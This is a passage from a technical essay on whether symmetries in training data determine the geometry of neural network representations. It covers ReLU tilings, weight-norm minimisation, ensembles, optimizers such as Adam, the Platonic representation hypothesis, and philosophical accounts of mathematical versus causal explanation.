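Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this freedom is general. If the data, the task and the loss all respect a symmetry, transforming the code by that symmetry leaves the expected loss unchanged, as long as the decoder changes to match. The Gram matrix stays the same only if the transformation acts on the representation as a rotation or reflection, which is true for linear units but generally not for ReLU units. Adding the same kind of noise to every response does not favour any offset either.

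Even an objective that directly fits the Gram matrix to a symmetric target gives every offset the same score. The idealised word-embedding loss also fits inner products to a symmetric table, but its vectors can take any values, and its best solution has a unique Gram matrix. The difference comes from the ReLU, which restricts the codes the network can produce.

More units reduce the ambiguity. For n units of the same breadth, where n is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity between stimuli at right angles varies with the offset by

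(2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. With many broad detectors, the similarity therefore depends almost entirely on the angle between the stimuli, and so again reflects the symmetry of the data. If the detectors become narrower as their number grows, the variation can remain.

### Drift and rotated images

Training may not settle on an offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay to train autoencoders with four hidden ReLU units on two-dimensional Gaussian data with no preferred direction. The units spread out evenly and then kept rotating, which changed the Gram matrix. Independent runs ended at different offsets.

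A wider network did not always prevent this. With 15 units and updates from one sample at a time, the units gathered into four perpendicular directions and then drifted together. They did not gather with less noisy updates, each averaged over 100 samples. When a penalty on total activity was added to this larger-batch training, it silenced all but four units, and the offset again differed between runs. The number of units that respond in distinct ways therefore matters more than the total number of units.

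For a uniform ring, the average activity is the same at every offset, so the penalty is too. For a finite set of stimuli, the average can depend on the offset. With four units and four evenly spaced stimuli, the average activity per stimulus at offset φ is cos φ + sin φ, which is 1 at 0 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees, so the penalty favours the orthogonal code. Regularisation could therefore fix the geometry of a finite ring such as the months, even though it does not fix that of a continuous ring.

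To test a less obvious symmetry, the researchers trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The networks received only pixels, but their hidden units came to tile the angle of rotation. Among networks with 15 active units, the offset correlated with the similarity of two images 25 degrees apart (0.76) but hardly at all with the reconstruction error (0.03). Pairs of networks with larger differences in offset scored lower on centred kernel alignment, a standard comparison of Gram matrices (a correlation of −0.91). In the four-unit example, two codes that do the same job can score as low as 0.82, where 1 means identical geometry.

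The Gram matrices of three pretrained vision models also changed when the researchers rotated the starting image. However, object recognition is not symmetric under rotation, so this does not show that the different geometries were equally useful.

### One function, many geometries

Turning a tiling keeps the spacing and shape of the detectors. The geometry can vary far more if any change that preserves the function is allowed. Suppose we add a fifth unit to the ring, with a preferred angle of 0 degrees, a response ten times as large as the others and an output weight of zero. The output does not change, but the squared length of the vector for the stimulus at 0 degrees rises from 1 to 101, so the Gram matrix of the four stimuli is no longer even approximately circulant.

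Two-layer linear networks have a similar freedom, because the second layer can undo any invertible change to the first, just as context vectors can undo a change to word vectors. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) arranged such a network's hidden vectors for items in a family tree into the shape of an elephant, while the network still gave the correct outputs. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), an invertible change to a hidden layer, with a matching change to the classifier, altered about 28 per cent of nearest neighbours but none of the predictions.

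Theiss and colleagues proved that this freedom grows with width in networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They fixed the function and a reference Gram matrix, then asked what correlations the network's Gram matrix could have with the reference. The range of possible correlations widens as units are added, until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 are generally possible with any reference. Image experiments often meet this condition because images have many pixels.

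In the tilings, by contrast, more units made the geometry less variable. The results are compatible because the tiling formula assumes evenly spaced units with equal responses, whereas Theiss and colleagues allow units of any size, including ones with no effect on the output. Adding units therefore helps to determine the geometry only if something else keeps their spacing even and their responses equal.

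### What a minimum norm selects

Keeping the weights small can provide that extra constraint. For example, if a single linear unit has input weight w and output weight a, and its output should equal its input, then aw = 1. The choices w = 1, a = 1 and w = 10, a = 0.1 compute the same function, but the second makes every entry of the Gram matrix 100 times as large. The sums of squared weights are 2 and 100.01, so minimising this sum selects the first choice, up to flipping both signs, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

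Noise in the weights has much the same effect. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and each weight has an independent error of variance s², the average squared error in the output is about s²(a² + w²). Noise in the input is multiplied by aw, which is 1 for every solution, so it gives no reason to prefer one solution over another.

Braun and colleagues found the same contrast in general two-layer linear networks. Requiring robustness to parameter noise restricts the geometry to one specific to the task, but requiring robustness to input noise or good generalisation does not. They also proved that minimising the size of the weights gives a unique Gram matrix, as does minimising the squared hidden activity plus the squared output weights, but the two matrices can differ. In their family-tree task, minimising activity gave a geometry that reflected the tree, while minimising weights also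 preserved similarities among the input vectors. An explanation based on efficient coding therefore needs to specify which quantity the network minimises.

The autoencoders for the ring of twelve features avoid much of this ambiguity because the encoder and decoder share a matrix, so one can't grow while the other shrinks to compensate. In the linear version, WᵀW is both the Gram matrix and the map from inputs to outputs (apart from the constants), so the function fully determines the geometry. Prieto and colleagues leave autoencoders with separate matrices to future work.

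For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues proved that minimising the squared weights removes units that do not contribute to the output, provided that the remaining units can reproduce the whole function. If a linear independence condition also holds, the Gram matrix is unique and is the same at every sufficient width. All six types of small XOR network they had found by training satisfy these conditions, including those whose enlarged versions had nearly uncorrelated geometries. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training reaches the minimum.

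Uniqueness can fail for a very simple function. A tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 can be written as

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

or as its mirror image, with x replaced by −x. After the weights are balanced, both versions have the same minimum norm. At x = 2, all three units respond in the first version and none respond in the second, so the two Gram matrices differ. The tent is symmetric under reflection, but each three-unit solution is one-sided. With six or more units, a network can also combine the two versions in any proportion at the same cost, which gives a continuous range of geometries.

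Minimizing the weight norm does not determine the offset of a tiling either. Rotating all the weight vectors on a ring together does not change their lengths, so every offset has the same sum of squares. The autoencoders that kept drifting did so despite training with weight decay. The theorem of Theiss and colleagues does not apply, because the bends in the responses of opposite units cancel and leave a purely linear function, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

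## When data symmetry is enough and when architecture or optimizer must be added

Word counts are enough to derive the circle of months. A ring of twelve features with the same shift symmetry, however, can produce a circle, six opposite pairs or twelve orthogonal vectors, depending on the network. Whether data symmetry is enough depends on what else the derivation can assume. A full derivation needs five premises:

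1. Symmetry: a transformation leaves some statistic of the data unchanged.
2. Sufficiency: the training objective depends on the data only through that statistic.
3. Uniqueness: all the best solutions have the same Gram matrix, so they differ at most by a rotation or reflection.
4. Training: the optimizer reaches a best solution.
5. Order: the largest eigenvalues belong to the waves that researchers observe in the leading components.

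Symmetry, sufficiency and uniqueness together give the best Gram matrix the same symmetry as the data. If we start with the best arrangement and give each month's vector to the next month, the new arrangement fits the data equally well. Because the best Gram matrix is unique, both arrangements have the same one, so the inner product of the January and March vectors equals that of the February and April vectors.

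The statistic can be anything from a table of pair counts to the whole distribution of the data. Choosing the whole distribution makes sufficiency trivial but uniqueness much harder to prove. In the table below, a dash marks premises that come after an outright failure. The table omits calendar arithmetic, which concerns how a geometry is used rather than how it arises.

| Case | Statistic | Symmetry | Sufficiency | Uniqueness | Training | Order |
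|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, years and chords in word vectors | Pair counts | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Places in word vectors | Pair counts | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Months and years in language models | Pair counts | Roughly | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Yes |
| Stars in language models | Pair counts | Roughly | No | – | – | – |
| Whole numbers in language models | Pair counts | No | – | – | – | – |
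| Beliefs about hidden states | Probabilities of future tokens | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| Rotated feature families | Whole distribution | Roughly | Yes | No | – | – |
| Local image filters | Pair correlations | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Waves from contrastive learning | Whole distribution | Roughly | Yes | No | – | – |
| Ring of twelve, linear autoencoder, two dimensions | Pair correlations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
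| Ring of twelve, ReLU autoencoder, six dimensions | Whole distribution | Yes | Yes | Unproved | Unproved | No |
| Four ReLU detectors on a continuous ring | Whole distribution | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |

For word vectors, uniqueness holds only in the idealised theory, with equal weights for all pairs.

When sufficiency fails, a better description of the data may fix the derivation. For example, pair correlations cannot explain local image filters, but the higher-order statistics of sharp edges can. A better description cannot help when uniqueness fails, because solutions with different geometries fit the same data equally well. The architecture, the optimizer or the starting weights must then determine which solution the network learns. Explaining how models represent whole numbers probably requires both a better description of the data and one of these other factors, since round numbers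 break the shift symmetry and models trained on identical text still differ.

### What a symmetric training process guarantees

Even when the solution is not unique, symmetry constrains the results of training, but only across many runs. If a transformation leaves the data distribution, the loss, the architecture, the distribution of initial weights and the update rule unchanged, it also leaves the distribution of trained networks unchanged.

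The proof compares one training run with a transformed copy of it. In a fully connected network, the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If a matrix U rotates the input, then

W(Ux) = (WU)x

so rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. If rotated inputs are as common as the originals and have the same labels, the rotated weights have the same loss as the original weights. The slopes of the loss match too, so a gradient step from the rotated weights ends at the rotated version of where a step from the original weights ends. The two runs therefore remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. If both starting points are equally likely, so are both end points.

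*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that data augmentation makes ensembles equivariant. The proof holds for networks of any width and for stochastic gradient descent on randomly transformed data. It covers every finite group and continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere.

A network with one hidden unit shows why a single run need not be symmetric. Let its output be ReLU(wx), and let the target be 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. Swapping the two inputs changes nothing, so w and −w have the same loss. For positive w, half the summed squared error is

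½[(w − 1)² + 1]

Training ends at w = 1 if w starts positive and at w = −1 if it starts negative. The unit responds only to the input 1 in the first case and only to −1 in the second. The only symmetric choice, w = 0, has a loss of 1 instead of ½, and after any small change to w, training moves towards one of the other two solutions. Each trained network therefore breaks the symmetry, but the two outcomes are equally likely, and their average output is ½ for both inputs.

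Gram matrices behave the same way. In the network with w = 1, the squared length of the representation is 1 for one input and 0 for the other, but the average over runs is ½ for both. For the four ReLU detectors on a ring, the inner product of the responses to two stimuli 90 degrees apart depends on the offset, but its average over all offsets is 1/π (about 0.32) for every such pair.

### Ensembles of asymmetric networks

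A deep ensemble averages the outputs of many networks that differ in their starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that such an ensemble can be exactly equivariant even though its members are not. They assumed infinitely many infinitely wide networks, a squared-error loss, a finite group, and a training set containing every transformed copy of every example.

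In the infinite-width limit, the average output depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel, a fixed function of pairs of inputs. Rotating both inputs leaves this kernel unchanged. Rotating a test image therefore has the same effect as rotating all the training images in the opposite direction, which only reorders a training set that already contains every rotation. If the labels do not depend on rotation, the average output stays the same. This holds throughout training, even for inputs unlike any in the training set.

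Gerken and Kessel then tested finite networks. One task was to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees doesn't change its energy. On inputs unlike the training data, a single network's predictions varied across the rotations by 82 per cent of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8 per cent.

They also trained networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same label to 15.2 of a digit's 16 orientations on average, compared with 12.8 for single networks trained on the same rotated pictures. A network with built-in rotation symmetry scored 15.1 rather than 16 because rotating an image by anything other than quarter turns requires interpolating between pixels.

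*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* tests what happens when its premises fail. The researchers trained ensembles of 1,000 convolutional networks on digits in four orientations and tested them on photographs. With symmetric filters, an average of 3.89 of the 4 orientations received the same label. With lopsided filters, whose rotated shapes the architecture does not allow, the average was 3.66. It rose to 3.82 when the lopsided filters were initialized from a symmetric distribution. Both the architecture and the initial weights therefore matter, though breaking the premises reduced the agreement between orientations surprisingly little.

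### Rotations and Adam

The argument above works for gradient descent but not for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of that coordinate's size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the signs of the coordinates. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step parallel to (1, 0). If we rotate the problem by 30 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.87, 0.5). A gradient-descent step also rotates by 30 degrees, but Adam's step rotates by 45 degrees and becomes parallel to (1, 1).

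DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) showed in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that a small rotation of the data can change what a network learns with Adam. Their two-dimensional data had two clusters in one class and one in the other, so the best boundary was curved. A ReLU network learned a curved boundary with Adam and a straight one with gradient descent. When the data were rotated by 5.6 degrees, the gradient-descent boundary rotated with them, but Adam's became straight and worse than gradient descent's. They also proved that a simplified, sign-only version of Adam behaves this way for suitable data at any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees.

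However, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that Adam respects transformations that only reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Many of the symmetries in the earlier cases are of this kind. Shifting the months or transposing chords reorders the rows of an embedding table, and a quarter turn reorders the pixels of a square image. Adam's dependence on coordinates therefore cannot explain why a network lacks one of these symmetries. It matters for rotations that mix coordinates, such as rotating a two-dimensional stimulus by an arbitrary angle.

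Adam can also affect a geometry without breaking the symmetry of the data. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the scores. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had its query and key matrices rotated. With gradient descent, the two models continued to compute the same function up to rounding error, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and their query-key products ended 56 per cent apart.

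Word embeddings are also products of two matrices. Singh compared nine optimizers on a simpler problem of this type, recovering a 40-by-40 table with three underlying patterns from too few measurements. The four optimizers that commute with rotations, including gradient descent, all recovered the table better than the five that do not. But broken rotation symmetry accounted for only about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and a version with one shared step size. The rest came from giving each coordinate its own step size, which weakens gradient descent's tendency to learn the largest patterns first. The theory of word vectors relies on that tendency when training stops early. Adam could therefore change the relative sizes of the waves in the month embeddings while leaving the shift symmetry intact.

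### Optimizers and the kind of solution

Respecting a symmetry does not determine which solution an optimizer finds. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also choose them for the kind of solution they find.

In the main example, three networks with one hidden layer started from the same weights and learned the same three tasks in turn, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled differently. One was trained with stochastic gradient descent, one with AdamW, and one with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The Shampoo network remembered the earlier tasks best, and most of the variance in its representations lay in fewer directions. In a second experiment, where networks learned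 the digits two at a time, representations of different digits were more similar with Adam than with Shampoo.

The Gram matrix determines how variance divides among directions, so these optimizers produced different geometries from the same data and starting weights. By Singh's criterion, gradient descent and Shampoo both commute with rotations, so rotation symmetry cannot explain the difference between them. The evidence is limited. The networks were small, and the runs also differed in learning rate and length because Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training early. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

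An optimizer can scale each update by a power of the weight's size. Small weights then hardly move, which favours solutions in which only a few weights are large. Rewriting each weight as a power of another parameter has much the same effect, so the boundary between architecture and optimizer is not always sharp.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Despite these influences, very different models often develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objective or type of data.

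"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures how similar two models are by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both and counting the neighbours they share. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when compared on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia.

Their derivation, like the one for months, starts from co-occurrence. The world consists of discrete events, and P(a,b) is the probability that events a and b occur close together. For an idealised contrastive learner, the best inner products are

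⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

This is the pointwise mutual information that word2vec approximates. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, images and captions have the same co-occurrence probabilities. A vision model and a language model should then have the same Gram matrix, apart from the constant.

The argument needs sufficiency, uniqueness and successful training, but not symmetry. Its weakest assumption is probably the one-to-one correspondence, since many captions can describe the same image. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may capture different information. Touch, for instance, can convey shape but not colour. Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger models and training on more tasks contribute to convergence. If so, convergence would not show that the data alone determine the geometry.

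Much of the criticism concerns measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike by chance. For unrelated representations with d dimensions and n test items, the expected centred kernel alignment grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recalculated the same score. After the correction, centred kernel alignment mostly stopped rising with model size. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

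Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items searched for neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the overlap between models for the same type of data stayed stable. With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may share little more than its broad category. The paper also cites two objections from 2025. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment depends on how much information the two types of data share, and two other groups found that models can behave alike despite different internal representations.

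Some of the similarity may come from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average centred kernel alignment of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe might explain part of the untrained models' high score, but that score is not evidence of learning.

The disagreement is partly about what convergence means. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the possible criteria in a lattice, with the agreement claimed by the hypothesis at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that assessing the hypothesis requires first specifying which transformations leave a representation equivalent. The symmetry derivations specify this, because they predict a Gram matrix up to rotation. Shared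 neighbours therefore support them only weakly. The data could determine roughly which items are close together while the architecture and optimizer affect the distances.

### Tests for the source of a geometry

Researchers can use several tests to separate the influence of the data from that of the network and its training.

| Test | Expected result if the data determine the geometry | Result that suggests another source |
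|---|---|---|
| Measure an untrained network | The geometry is absent | The geometry is already there |
| Change the relevant statistic and keep everything else | The geometry changes as predicted | The geometry stays the same |
| Keep the data and change the architecture or optimizer | The Gram matrix stays the same | The Gram matrix changes |
| Repeat training from new random weights | Every run gives the same Gram matrix | Runs differ, even if their average is symmetric |
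| Train twins that start as the same function in rotated coordinates | The twins stay together | The twins separate |
| Shuffle the labels and recalculate the score | The score falls sharply | The score stays high, so the measure is unreliable |

An untrained network can have a geometry that comes from the data and not from learning, because similar images usually produce similar responses even with random weights. The twin test needs a control pair that differs only by a tiny random change, since rounding errors can also grow during training. Singh found that twins trained with Muon eventually separated, but so did the control pair.

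Changing the data is usually the most informative test if the change affects little else. Artificial data make this easier. For example, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses synthetic languages that share higher-level grammar rules but differ in lower-level ones, so the researchers know exactly what the languages have in common.

One test can also identify effects of both data and architecture. For example, rotating the training photographs showed that both the images and the pooling layers affect a network's sensitivity to orientation.

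## Whether the explanation is mathematical or causal

The derivation of the month circle combines two contingent premises with a theorem. The first premise is that how often two months occur together in English text depends mainly on how far apart they are, which might not have been true if people had written differently. The theorem is that the eigenvectors of a symmetric circulant table are waves, whatever the text. The second premise, which connects the first to the theorem, is that training builds the word vectors from the table's leading eigenvectors.

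Researchers describe the result in words that could fit either a mathematical or a causal explanation. Karkada and colleagues write that translation symmetry "drives" the formation of these shapes, which sounds causal, but also that they "prove" that the symmetry governs them. Storan and colleagues call the geometry "a consequence" of symmetry in the data, which could mean a causal effect or a logical implication. Philosophers of science disagree about which part of such an argument explains the result.

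### Strawberries and tossed sticks

Much of the mathematics in science helps to describe causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Halley's comet, where a calculation can explain why the orbit takes 75 years. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) argues that some explanations are different. A mother with 23 strawberries and three children fails to share them evenly without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, so no other way of handing them out would have worked.

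Lange calls such an explanation distinctively mathematical. It can mention causes, such as the number of strawberries, which is a cause of the failure on most theories of causation because the mother would have succeeded with 24. But in Lange's view it explains by showing that the failure was inevitable, with a necessity stronger than that of ordinary causal laws, and not by describing causes. Its premises must either have this stronger necessity or be taken for granted in the question, as the number of strawberries is here.

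Lange compares this with symmetry explanations in physics. Energy is conserved because the laws of nature do not change over time, and this symmetry limits what the laws could be without causing anything. Lange's later book, *Because Without Cause*, discusses such cases as explanations by constraint. The symmetry of the month counts is a regularity in what people happen to write, not a constraint in this sense. Similar regularities can fail, as the one in the year counts does around the world wars.

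An example from Peter Lipton is closer to the months. If we throw a bundle of sticks into the air so that they tumble, more of them will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical at any moment. Half of all directions lie within 30 degrees of horizontal, but only 13 per cent lie within 30 degrees of vertical. The explanation also assumes that the throw and the air favour no direction. Lange thinks the example is ambiguous. If we ask how such an even throw can have such an uneven result, we take the evenness for granted and the explanation is mathematical. If we ask only what produced the result, the evenness is part of the answer and the explanation is causal.

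### Narrowing the question

Questions about the months are ambiguous in the same way. Lange's discussion of honeycombs suggests how to separate their meanings. Bees build hexagonal cells because natural selection favoured bees that used less wax. This explanation is causal, even though it relies on a theorem about hexagons. Thomas Hales's 1999 proof explains, without any biology, the narrower fact that no division of a flat comb into equal areas would use less wax than hexagons.

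Applying the same distinction to word vectors gives the following results.

| Question | What the answer needs | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why do the months form a circle in these vectors? | The counts, the training and the theorem | Causal |
| Why does the slowest wave carry the most variance? | A kernel that falls off smoothly, and the training | Causal |
| Why do the best-fitting vectors for any shift-symmetric table vary in waves? | The theorem | Mathematical |

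The studies of months mainly aim to answer the top question, so by Lange's standards their explanation as a whole is causal and contains a mathematical part.

### The case for the theorem

The theorem may still provide most of the explanation, because so much else can change without affecting the result. The kernel can have any values that depend only on separation. The vectors can come from word2vec or from a direct calculation of eigenvectors, and either procedure involves thousands of details that make no difference to whether the months vary in waves.

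Lange's example of the double pendulum makes this argument more precise. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from another, and two angles describe its position. Each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form the surface of a doughnut. A theorem about such surfaces implies that any double pendulum has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. We can also find these positions by calculating the forces, but the calculation differs for each pendulum. If we explain two very different pendulums separately in this way, it looks like a coincidence that both have at least four such positions. According to Lange, only the mathematical explanation shows why this is not a coincidence.

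Similarly, suppose two collections of text have different kernels, and we calculate the month vectors for each. The calculations would show that both sets of vectors vary in waves, but not that they had to. The theorem shows that they had to, because of a feature the two collections share.

There is an even closer parallel with the strawberries. When Karkada and colleagues deleted the month counts, they failed to destroy the circle. In their model, if the vocabulary contains enough seasonal words, no change confined to 144 entries of the table can noticeably disturb the leading waves. The attempt failed because it could not have succeeded, just as the mother's did. (For a real vocabulary, this also requires large enough gaps between the eigenvalues.)

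However, the pendulum argument also needs Newton's second law, which describes how any force affects motion. Lange allows this because the law would still hold if the forces were different, so it belongs to the framework in which causes operate. The premise about training does not have this status, because four ReLU detectors trained on a perfectly symmetric ring can have a Gram matrix without that symmetry. The theorem about circulant tables is still true then, but it does not apply to the detectors' Gram matrix. So the theorem explains what two sets of word vectors have in common only if both came from a process that fits the table in the right way.

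### The case for the data as a cause

In James Woodward's interventionist account (*Making Things Happen*, 2003), X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. An explanation must answer what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions.

On this account the theorem cannot be a cause, because nobody can intervene on it, but it can still describe how the effect depends on the cause. Lange gives an example from physics. The electric field near a long, evenly charged wire is the sum of the contributions from all its segments, and calculating it uses the fact that the integral of the cosine from −90 to 90 degrees is 2. Nobody could change that fact, yet the explanation is causal because it describes how the charges produce the field. The derivation for the months has a similar form, since it adds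 up a contribution from every month, weighted by the counts.

One can also use the derivation to answer Woodward's what-if questions. If each season occurred more often with its opposite than with its neighbours, the first component would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. If the kernel fell off more slowly, the fast waves would be smaller relative to the slow ones.

Some experiments have made such changes. In one, copying every chord sequence into all twelve keys made the transposition symmetry exact, and the circle of fifths in the model's representations became more regular. This comes close to intervening on the symmetry alone, but the copying also added examples of rare chords.

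Changing the number base is a cleaner intervention in one respect, because the task is still addition. Writing the sums in base 15 instead of base 10 replaced the classes for 2 and 10 with classes for 3 and 15. The notation is therefore one cause of the geometry, and the tokenizer is another, since changing it can also remove the classes. Interventionism allows an effect to have many causes, so evidence that the data matter is not evidence against the network also being a cause.

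The classes did not appear in base 16. The proposed explanation is partly mathematical, because no network can split addition modulo 16 into two independent, smaller problems, however it is trained. This explains why that method is unavailable, but not whether networks need it to form separable classes. That is a causal question, which further experiments could test.

### Which counts cause the circle

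The month deletion is harder to interpret because the circle survived it. After the edit, every entry for a pair of months was zero. Such a table is still shift-symmetric, but all its eigenvalues are zero, so the derivation from the months' own counts predicts no circle. The theorem is still correct, but the circle does not depend on the twelve-by-twelve table alone, so applying the theorem only to that table gives the wrong prediction.

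At 1,000 dimensions, then, the circle does not depend on how often the months co-occur with one another, given the rest of Wikipedia. These counts could still be a cause, because they and the rest of the data may each be able to produce the circle alone. To find out what each can do, one has to vary it while the other is removed.

Karkada and colleagues tested one of the two sources. They kept the months' counts with each other at zero and restored the circle with a few seasonal words, so the months' counts with those words can determine whether the circle appears. The opposite test would remove the seasonal words and keep the months' counts with each other. The original derivation predicts a circle there too, if the vectors have enough dimensions.

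Which counts cause the circle also depends on the width of the embedding, because the deletion would destroy the circle in an embedding wide enough to reproduce the whole edited table.

If the latent-season model is right, the seasonal pattern of writing is a common cause of both sets of counts. The months' counts with one another could produce a circle on their own, but their correlation with the circle would be partly due to this common cause. A stronger intervention would target the common cause, for example by replacing every month name in the text with one chosen at random. Apart from noise, all twelve names would then have the same associations with each other and with words such as "ski", and the theory predicts that the circle would disappear.

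The deletion is therefore evidence for a causal explanation of the circle, but one based on how thousands of words vary with the season rather than on a fact about twelve words.

### Dependence without causation

Several philosophers want to keep Woodward's questions but drop the requirement that the answers be causal. *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (Woodward, 2018) explores this option. One could accept answers that do not describe the results of interventions, or let an explanation rely on generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons.

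Reutlinger (2015), in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Non-Causal Explanations?*, proposes that causal and non-causal explanations all work by showing how the fact to be explained depends on other facts. One of Reutlinger's examples is Euler's explanation of why nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if at most two landmasses have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Removing any one bridge would have left two odd landmasses and made the walk possible.

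*Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics* (Saatsi and French, 2018) applies the same idea to symmetries. A symmetry explains a fact if we can say how the fact would have differed had the symmetry been different, and this dependence need not be causal.

The theory of word vectors gives unusually detailed answers of this kind. Shift symmetry around a cycle gives waves that complete a whole number of periods around it, and symmetry under rotations of a sphere gives spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues' theorem for arbitrary finite groups extends the list much further. Its generality adds to its explanatory value because it covers symmetries that the months do not have. It is less informative about what happens without any symmetry, since counts can be irregular in countless ways.

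A researcher can intervene on the symmetries of a dataset by transposing music or rewriting a corpus, but nobody can make the laws of nature vary with time to see whether energy is still conserved. Saatsi and French's account therefore applies to the months, but it does not make the explanation of their shape non-causal. A theorem can describe how the shape depends on the symmetry, and the symmetry can still be the cause of the shape.

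### Running the derivation backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's criteria admit explanations in the wrong direction, such as reversed versions of his own examples. In one, a mother has divided all her strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and 23 is not divisible by three, so she did not start with 23. The argument is valid and gives a good reason to believe its conclusion, but it does not explain how many strawberries she had, which depends on how many she picked or bought.

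The month derivation is also reversible, because the positions of the vectors imply that the table is shift-symmetric. In the four-season example, the vectors lie on a circle of radius 0.67, with alternating heights of 0.27 and −0.27. The inner product of winter and spring, calculated before rounding, is −0.075. Adding 0.475 for the constant wave that centring removed gives 0.4, the original entry in the table. The same steps give 0.1 for winter and summer.

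Yet the vectors do not explain the counts. Moving "January" to another part of the embedding leaves Wikipedia unchanged, whereas changing Wikipedia and training again can move "January". The algebra is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the fact that training reads the text. Elber-Dorozko (2018), in *Manipulation is key*, argues that even a non-causal relation explains only if it allows manipulation and control. By this test too, the explanation runs from the counts to the vectors. (Language models now write text that later models may learn from, so a model's geometry could influence a future corpus. In that case the causal order would be different, but the algebra would not.)

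The objection also applies to some of the evidence for the theory. Storan and colleagues estimated some of their kernels, such as the one for ChordBERT, from a model's own activations. These kernels cannot explain the geometry of the activations, however well they match it, because they were derived from it.

### Lange's reply

Povich reports in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) that Lange's 2018 reply to Craver and Povich relies on what a question takes for granted. In a genuine mathematical explanation, the empirical fact is understood to be constitutive of the task or arrangement. Having 23 strawberries is part of the task the mother attempts, whereas having divided them evenly is not part of owning a certain number of strawberries.

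This reply works fairly well for word vectors. The table being fitted is part of what defines the training task, so a different table would mean a different task. But a table of word counts is the same whether or not anyone fits vectors to it. The reply therefore allows the forward explanation and excludes the reverse one.

Treating the table as part of the task raises two problems. First, we treat it that way because the training procedure takes the table as input and produces the vectors as output, so the direction of explanation still seems to come from the order in which things happen, as Craver and Povich maintain. Second, if the question presupposes a symmetric table, the symmetry can't be part of the answer. The mathematical explanation then shows why vectors fitted to such a table vary in waves, but not why the vectors for months in a real model do.

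Craver and Povich also doubt that presuppositions can separate the two directions, because the empirical premise of a reversed explanation can be put into the question. For example, we could ask why the table that these circular vectors reproduce is shift-symmetric. Craver and Povich add that the same move can turn a causal explanation into a mathematical one. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. If the question already includes the height, the angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, the answer needs only trigonometry.

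This move is especially problematic for neural networks because training is a computation. The final weights follow mathematically from the program, the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples, apart from variations in how the hardware rounds numbers. If a question could presuppose all of these, every fact about a trained network, even a single misspelt word in its output, would have a distinctively mathematical explanation, which would make the category useless.

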